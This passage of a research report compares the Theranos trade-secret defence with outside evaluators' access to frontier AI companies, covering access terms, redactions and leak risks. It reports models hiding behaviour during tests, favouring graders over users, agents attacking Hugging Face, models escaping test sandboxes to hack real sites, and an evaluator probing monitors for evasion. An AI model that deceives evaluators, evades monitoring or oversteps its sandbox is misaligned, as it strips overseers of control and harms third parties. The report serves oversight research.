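| 3 | Wire fraud: Eisenman | No verdict | Guilty |
| 4 | Wire fraud: Lucas | No verdict | Guilty |
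| 5 | Wire fraud: Tolbert | No verdict | Guilty |
| 6 | Wire fraud: Grossman | Guilty | Guilty |
| 7 | Wire fraud: Peterson | Guilty | Guilty |
| 8 | Wire fraud: Mosley | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud: a patient | Dismissed during trial | Guilty |
| 10–12 | Wire fraud: patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

These verdicts do not show what the jurors thought of the trade-secret defence, because they were general verdicts, in which a jury answers "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count and gives no reasons. The jurors who convicted Holmes may have disbelieved her about Siemens, or they may have believed her and convicted her because of the logos or the revenue figures.

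Holmes's jury could not agree on the count concerning Lucas, the one investor who described a warning about leaks. The deadlock was neither an acquittal nor a finding that the warning was sincere. All three undecided counts involved shares sold in late 2013, while all three wire fraud convictions involved shares sold to new investors in 2014. Lucas and Eisenman had dealt with Theranos since 2006, so some jurors may have doubted that false statements in 2013 persuaded them, but this is a guess. Balwani's jury, which heard somewhat different evidence, convicted him on all three counts that Holmes's jury left undecided.

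Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. Holmes's sentence was later reduced to 123 months, according to *You Can See Everything Elizabeth Holmes Said Under Oath* (Bower, 2026). Davila also ordered the two to pay $452 million in restitution, including $54.5 million to Walgreens and Safeway. Holmes said she had withheld information from both retailers to protect trade secrets.

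### The SEC case and the appeals

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought its own fraud case in March 2018, more than three years before Holmes testified. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) alleges that Theranos ran the vast majority of patient tests on "modified and industry-standard commercial analyzers". The trade-secret explanation does not cover the industry-standard machines.

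No court ruled on a trade-secret defence in the SEC's case against Theranos and Holmes, because both settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Holmes agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, return 18.9 million shares and give up voting control of the company. She also accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC chose to litigate its claims against Balwani.

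The Ninth Circuit upheld both executives' convictions, their sentences and the restitution order in February 2025. It issued an amended opinion in December 2025 and declined to rehear the case. The appeal dealt mainly with evidence and sentencing, such as whether former laboratory staff had given expert opinions without following the procedure for expert witnesses. The court's summary of the issues does not mention trade secrets, so the ruling neither accepts nor rejects Holmes's explanation.

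Balwani then petitioned the Supreme Court. Law360's *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices* reports that he argued the Ninth Circuit had applied the wrong standard of review to his claim that prosecutors failed to correct false testimony by investors. The Supreme Court's docket for *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that he filed the petition on 21 May 2026, that the government waived its right to respond, and that the justices were to consider it on 28 September. They declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*, so his convictions stand.

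### What the federal inspectors found

In late 2015, about a year after the last investment listed in the indictment, the Theranos laboratory was inspected without warning by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories. CMS concluded that deficiencies in the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and found quality-control failures involving both the Edison and the modified commercial machines.

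In a quality-control check, a technician runs a sample with a known value and sees whether the machine's result falls within an acceptable range. Cheung testified that the Edison failed about one in four of these checks. Under cross-examination, she agreed that the laboratory could not release patient results while a failure was unresolved. She still worried about the results it did release, because replacing one Edison with another did not fix whatever was causing so many failures.

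Holmes hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director in March 2016 to respond to the CMS report. He reviewed validation reports, quality-control results and the distribution of patients' results from 2014 and 2015. The laboratory concluded that any result it had reported from an Edison might have affected a patient. Theranos voided about 50,000 to 60,000 Edison tests, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Kingshuk Das — Direct/Cross*. Das told Holmes that the machines had apparently never worked properly. She blamed the way the laboratory was run, but he found that explanation unsatisfying.

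The inspectors could see all this because section 263a of title 42 of the U.S. Code allows federal inspectors to enter a certified laboratory during working hours, with or without notice. They may see any equipment, records and information they consider relevant to whether the laboratory is following the rules, and may copy what they find. A laboratory that refuses can lose its certificate and, with it, the right to test patients' samples. The statute makes no exception for trade secrets. Grossman could only threaten to withhold his fund's money, and he chose to invest it.

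The inspectors also knew which records to ask for. An investor would have learned far more from a file of failed quality-control checks than from a demonstration, and Theranos could have shown that file to an expert without explaining how to modify an ADVIA.

Regulators could still be misled even with legal access. Laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, which checks their results on samples supplied for the purpose. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these samples on other manufacturers' machines while it ran patients' samples on its own. The proficiency results alone would therefore not have shown an inspector how accurate Theranos's machines were. Cheung said that during her time there, regulators received results from conventional methods and none from the Edison. She later reported her concerns to CMS.

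Disclosure to the FDA, if it happened as Holmes described, was not a comparable check, because an agency can receive a confidential description of a machine without establishing that its results are accurate. Walgreens and the investors also would have learned nothing from it.

An IPWatchdog commentary on the affair and trade secret law calls secrecy the "most important enabler" of the Theranos con. It blames greed, hubris and denial rather than the law, and suggests that the fraud might never have happened if investors and partners had insisted on understanding the technology. Grossman's experience makes this doubtful, since he did press for answers. The inspection better supports the commentary's view that secrecy and oversight can coexist, because CMS could examine the quality-control records and warn that patients were in danger without revealing to Siemens how to run a finger-stick sample.

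## What can outside evaluators see inside frontier AI companies?

The federal inspectors who examined the Theranos laboratory had a legal right to see any record they considered relevant. Outside evaluators have no such right at AI companies, so they see only what each company agrees to show them. Six METR staff work inside Anthropic with roughly the same tools as the company's own risk teams, and OpenAI has admitted four organisations on narrower terms. Anthropic can remove some kinds of confidential material from METR's reports, and OpenAI can ask its evaluators to redact and delay theirs. Under the current terms, neither company can block those reports outright.

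### The levels of access

An evaluator with black-box access to a finished model can send it inputs and read its outputs. That is enough to learn whether the model can do something dangerous when asked. OpenAI arranged for outside organisations to test, among other things, how well GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

If the model breaks into the target computer, the evaluator knows that it can. If it fails, the evaluator learns less, because the model may lack the ability or may have recognised the test and held back. Apollo Research calls a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", and warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards.

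Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator with access to earlier checkpoints can find out when a behaviour first appeared and whether later training made it better or worse. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that outside assessors of its model o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research reports that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on, models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what the user asked for. Testing only the finished model might reveal that preference but could not show that training was strengthening it.

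Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. An evaluator who can read the raw version, known as the chain of thought, may learn why the model did something. Suppose a model in a test declines to copy itself onto another server. Its answer looks the same whether it judged the act wrong or suspected someone was watching, but its reasoning might show which. However, a model may leave out its real reasons. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes investigating whether reasoning about undermining human control would be detectable.

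The risk depends on what the company does with a model as well as on the model itself. Internal documents and incident records can show how employees use the model, what has already gone wrong, and whether the company's public account is accurate. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

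An evaluator with access to a company's internal monitoring systems, which watch AI agents for suspicious behaviour, can try to evade them instead of only reading a description of how they work. METR reports that in 2026 a member of its staff spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic with a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities.

At all of these levels, the company chooses what to hand over, and evaluators can ask only for things they know or guess exist. Someone with employee-like access can also come across things that nobody at the company thought, or wanted, to share. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry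 it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots".

Real arrangements mix these levels. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that in its longest study of Anthropic so far, METR interviewed employees and examined internal data but did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Most employees of a large company don't have unrestricted access either, so "employee-like" access is a vague standard until someone specifies which employees it refers to.

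Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

### Why testing the final version is too late

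Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which became public over the summer. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

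Companies use new models internally, often long before they release them. Apollo worries that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, might set up unsupervised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. This harm could occur before an outsider tests the version meant for the public.

Many risks also depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A model is more dangerous if the company's monitoring misses some of the places where it runs, and an evaluator who sees only the model can't tell how careful the company is.

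Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness. Testing earlier doesn't solve this, because a model may recognise a test at any stage of its training. Records of how the model behaved during ordinary work inside the company are more useful, because nobody was testing it then.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it had spent the preceding months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its reasons are still good reasons to give evaluators early checkpoints, internal records and a look at the monitoring. They are weaker support for the employee-equivalent access that Apollo says is required, because a company could in principle supply all those things from a list. The case for going further rests on the chance that the list omits something important, by accident or on purpose. Evaluators also still need to test the final version, because customers will use that version and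 the last stages of training may have changed it.

### METR's first reviews of 2026

METR has produced most of the public evidence on what deeper access achieves. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this argument partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, and it gave METR non-public material to check.

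METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that someone who saw only Anthropic's summary could hardly have found.

METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. METR agreed with it anyway, because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR was able to identify a poor argument because it had access to the report, but the evidence that led it to agree came largely from outside the company. METR published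 its original review alongside an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published later in May, covered four companies. METR examined whether the AI agents in use inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

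METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. It says each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR also drew on the three-week placement at Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had initiated as a separate project.

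METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop in the following months. Black-box tests could not have supported this finding, because it depends on how well each company monitors its own agents. In a progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) wrote that its deep access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

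METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and, as a courtesy, sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could leave the project without METR disclosing it, as long as the company had not yet approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this in the text only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without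 a note.

METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its choices. It contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any careful author might do the same, but an evaluator that may need the same company's permission next year has an extra reason to, and readers can't tell how often that reason was decisive.

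### METR's autumn reports on Anthropic

In the autumn METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, with very different levels of access. For their October review of the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called the result relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR also had a great deal of other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic probably didn't welcome that finding, so its publication is some evidence of METR's independence.

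The larger project behind that second review was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

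METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before depends heavily on the method. Lorica gives 1.1 to 2.9 times for different ways of analysing the test scores, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Readers cannot easily check these figures. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so another expert might well have reached a different number.

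### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that each frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. Under the proposal, which Gyges quotes in full, the evaluators would report incidents, verify that companies keep their safety commitments, and help assess both how companies train their models and the finished products. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to this immediately, whatever other companies did.

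Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September with a vow, according to NPR, to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Details of the Hugging Face attack had recently alarmed people in the field, and public concern about catastrophic risk was high.

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is much easier to keep than the ones Amodei and Altman made. As Anthropic summarises it, the pledge concerns whether a company has outside evaluators, so a company could plausibly fulfil it by paying someone to run black-box tests.

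Anthropic and OpenAI both began to give details within days. On 18 September Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

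### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic set out the terms of METR's employee-like access on 15 October. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement at length, METR's staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

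As written, this access comes close to what Amodei promised. But his promise applied to embedded evaluators in general, and so far only METR has this access. In September Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. In October it said evaluators other than METR would see less and have more limited rights to publish.

That group includes Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead its work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. The group also includes SecureBio. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the evaluation may feel more exposed.

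### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation required. Those resources could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. OpenAI agreed a separate scope with each organisation.

OpenAI says Apollo will test four claims (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control. For this, Apollo will see selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

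METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second project that would test OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its results to make their models safer. Mowshowitz said this looks a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well be valuable, but it is closer to engineering help than to an outside check.

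Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms of access. From early December, its staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their raw chain of thought. They can also examine selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts, and documents explaining why OpenAI considers its models safe. OpenAI approves each member of the team in advance. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report its requests and any refusals. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

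Transluce, one of the organisations OpenAI chose, also wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. This makes it hard to argue that the programme already fulfils Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

Access to employees is the most contentious issue. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its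 relationships with assessors over time.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping evaluators out of its Slack, which probably holds years of messages about products, customers and colleagues that have nothing to do with safety. Its case for having to know about evaluators' conversations with employees beforehand is weaker. Evaluators need to hear from employees who know about problems that management would rather not discuss, and those employees may not come forward if OpenAI has to know first.

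Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it does not meet that pledge. Both judgements seem right based on the terms made public so far, which the companies and evaluators have described as follows.

| Evaluator and company | What it can see | How long | Who pays | What it may publish |
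|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report*) | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, information on use and monitoring | 16 February to 16 March | METR's donors | An industry report; each company approved the release of its own non-public facts |
| METR at Anthropic (acceleration study) | Internal data and about fifteen employees, without unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | 11 weeks | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free tokens | Its conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
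| METR at Anthropic (announced in October) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Ongoing | METR's donors | Its risk assessments; Anthropic can redact within set categories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR | Unclear | Anthropic | Less than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and approved employees | Four months | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
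| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | METR's donors | Its findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings as the work goes on |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | One report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

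### Whether the companies have a veto

Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review of the misalignment section. The reviewers had started before the new arrangement and expected different terms in future. Under the current terms, announced on 15 October, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted content.

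The redactions in METR's acceleration study do not fit the new description very well. For that report, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is far broader than a few set categories, and it removed most of the best evidence. METR began the study in August, before either pledge, so the two organisations may have agreed its terms earlier. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower categories leave more of the evidence unredacted.

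OpenAI's terms do not give it a general veto either. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. Apollo says OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for a delay, which is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but a long delay could leave readers with a report on models that OpenAI has already replaced.

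Two of OpenAI's conditions come close to letting it veto particular findings. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce caught one of those models deceiving its users, the board's Safety and Security Committee would receive the full findings, but the public would not. That is a serious gap if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise while a model is used only internally.

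### The other companies

Much less is public about the rest of the industry. Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*, on the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have published an agreement for embedded evaluators since then. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI were not among the four participants, and any terms on which they admit outside evaluators don't appear to be public. Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that describes third-party assessments as a complement to a company's internal safety work that is particularly valuable for models approaching dangerous levels of capability. A member could accept that description and still give evaluators only black-box access.

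## How do AI companies use the leak argument, and how real is the risk?

In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Employees have stolen AI secrets, and companies have copied rivals' models from the models' outputs. But none of the leaks described below came from an evaluator, and the risk of leaks is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they see.

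### The October negotiations

Reuters reported on 13 October that the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters based its account on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

A month earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in a document published on 22 September, OpenAI also mentioned the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

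Both companies held out for strict control until at least 5 October, the two people told Reuters (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could require METR to make certain redactions but could not veto its reports. It is unclear whether the evaluators had refused to give way or the companies had reconsidered.

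Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve entire reports. It usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

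People on one side of a negotiation may exaggerate the other side's requests, and readers can't judge how well placed Reuters's sources were. But the companies' replies confirm a good part of the story. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves some evaluators' reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. It said it does this because the firms are inexperienced, a reason unrelated to leaks. An inexperienced evaluator may well misread a result, but Anthropic could point out the mistake in a draft and leave the final decision to the evaluator.

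Control over publication would also do very little about evaluators who go to work for a rival, because they would still remember what they had learned. The companies were discussing other precautions against that, such as observers and limits on working for two companies at once. Editorial control helps only if the report itself would reveal a secret, and redaction is enough to prevent that.

Reuters noted that the companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. A company about to sell shares has reason to dislike an alarming safety report, even one that contains no secrets. This doesn't prove that either company wanted to suppress bad news, but the power to approve reports would let a company do so, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a particular cut was made to protect secrets or to hide bad news.

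### Limits and refusals

Companies have mostly used the leak argument to restrict publication. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out of its public report details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, according to METR staff member Lucas Sato. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered company review reasonable for a report that was not meant to serve as robust formal oversight.

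In another 2025 review, of a pilot version of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR found that on balance the company's publicly stated reasons justified its redactions, and that the public version marked them accurately. A year later, the redactions in METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models were a much greater loss to readers, because they covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had seen far more internal data by then, so Anthropic had more to remove and had not necessarily become more secretive.

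In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a report on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. There were limits on both the investigators' access and what they could publish. According to Radar Digital, they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of what the agents did. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it. They said the report identified anything else relevant to their conclusions that they had left out.

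A company can protect a trade secret without influencing a report's emphasis or tone. The comments may have been fair, and the investigators were free to say they had made changes. But readers can't see a change of emphasis as they can a blacked-out paragraph.

Incomplete data could have done more damage than either. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigators reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million cache entries, and that some of their major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller data. The first data may have been incomplete for purely practical reasons. But if the investigators had received nothing more, they could have published a report in good faith, with no redactions, that lacked those findings, and readers would have had no sign that anything was missing.

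The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had limited access. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it did. OpenAI did not refuse all testing, and the limit may have had nothing to do with fear of leaks.

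Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing in September 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) does not mention trade secrets or leaks as a reason. Politics may explain the refusal better. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the US government had asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute and dropped the request in October. Anthropic was still willing to admit other outsiders, since on the day of Semafor's report it promised METR "wide-ranging access" to investigate Anthropic's own security incidents.

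Anthropic has also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models, partly on safety-related prompts, according to *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI’s Access to Claude*. OpenAI was both a customer and a rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats outside monitors.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They later came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A company that lets its closest competitor test a finished model can hardly argue that giving a nonprofit the same black-box access is too dangerous. This reasoning doesn't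 extend to training records and unreleased models, because customers never see those.

### How AI secrets get out

The case for secrecy is strongest when competitors are closely matched and can act quickly on what they learn. Robusto, who spoke to Tech Brew (2025) about a report on AI transparency, said that secrecy brings "a large competitive advantage" and that competitors can use even small disclosures. A hint about which training method worked might save a rival months of failed experiments.

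Employees have stolen such information. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, which under US law means stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. Ding had copied confidential files about the computing systems Google uses for AI while he was involved with technology companies in China.

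Disputes over recruitment are more common and harder to judge. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, and then OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied it. Companies fear that embedded evaluators will likewise get legitimate access and then move to a competitor. These cases make that fear reasonable, even though the people involved were employees.

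Companies can also copy a model without entering its developer's offices, by distillation, which means training their own model on the original's outputs. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency regards Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). American companies do it too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had distilled from OpenAI's models, according to the newsletter cere-bro (2026).

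A company can't prevent distillation by keeping evaluators out, because anyone who can use the model can collect its outputs. It can make the outputs less useful for copying the model, for example by hiding the model's raw reasoning from customers. The company therefore has reason to be careful about evaluators who read the raw reasoning, since long extracts might help someone train a competing model. But an evaluator who reads a few hundred transcripts on the company's computers could not easily use them that way.

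Suppliers are another weak point. In October 2026, security testers exploited weaknesses in third-party software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging system its employees use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it the scariest hack of that period and noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work on Slack. The testers were friendly, so the break-in apparently did no great harm. A company that kept out every evaluator would still be exposed to attackers coming through a supplier.

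Earlier in 2026, an accidental data leak exposed a draft describing the unreleased model Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities, according to FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Safety Breaches Discovered as Anthropic's New 'Claude Mythos' Model Leaks*. Anthropic survived the early disclosure, as most companies survive most leaks. A frontier AI company that loses one secret still has its computing power, staff and customers.

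The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be much more serious. Whoever had them could run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Foreign governments have strong reasons to want them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a hacking group it suspected was based in China had tried and failed to compromise its employees' email accounts, though it is not clear that the attackers were after weights.

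An evaluator can usually work without a copy of the weights. Black-box tests do not require one, and researchers can study a model's internals on the developer's machines. A company can therefore guard against the most damaging leak without denying evaluators access to training records, incident reports or staff.

None of these leaks and thefts involved an external evaluator. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that evaluators are safe, because few evaluators had deep access before 2026, and a company that discovered a leak might settle the matter quietly.

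Evaluators also pose a risk that most employees do not, because they can work for several competitors. METR has staff inside Anthropic and a separate agreement with OpenAI. Even a scrupulous researcher who had worked at both could reveal something about one company's technique by asking the other an unusually well-informed question about it.

On the other hand, an engineer who takes secrets to a rival may get a better job, while an evaluator caught doing so would probably lose access to every company it works with. There are also far fewer evaluators. Anthropic has let in six people from METR, but it has thousands of employees.

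### Outside tests that reached real systems

Outside testing can also endanger people unconnected to the company or the evaluator. When evaluators test a model's hacking ability, they often switch off some of its safeguards to see how dangerous it can be. In several such tests in 2026, models went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack and acted on real systems.

Some of this happened in tests built by Irregular, a security firm that works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular's test environment should have been offline, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models broke into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's. The model appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise.

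Anthropic found four incidents of the same kind, all in evaluations built by one partner. BTW Media identifies the partner as Irregular and attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic stopped the affected tests on 23 July and notified Irregular and three affected organisations four days later. One incident occurred in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

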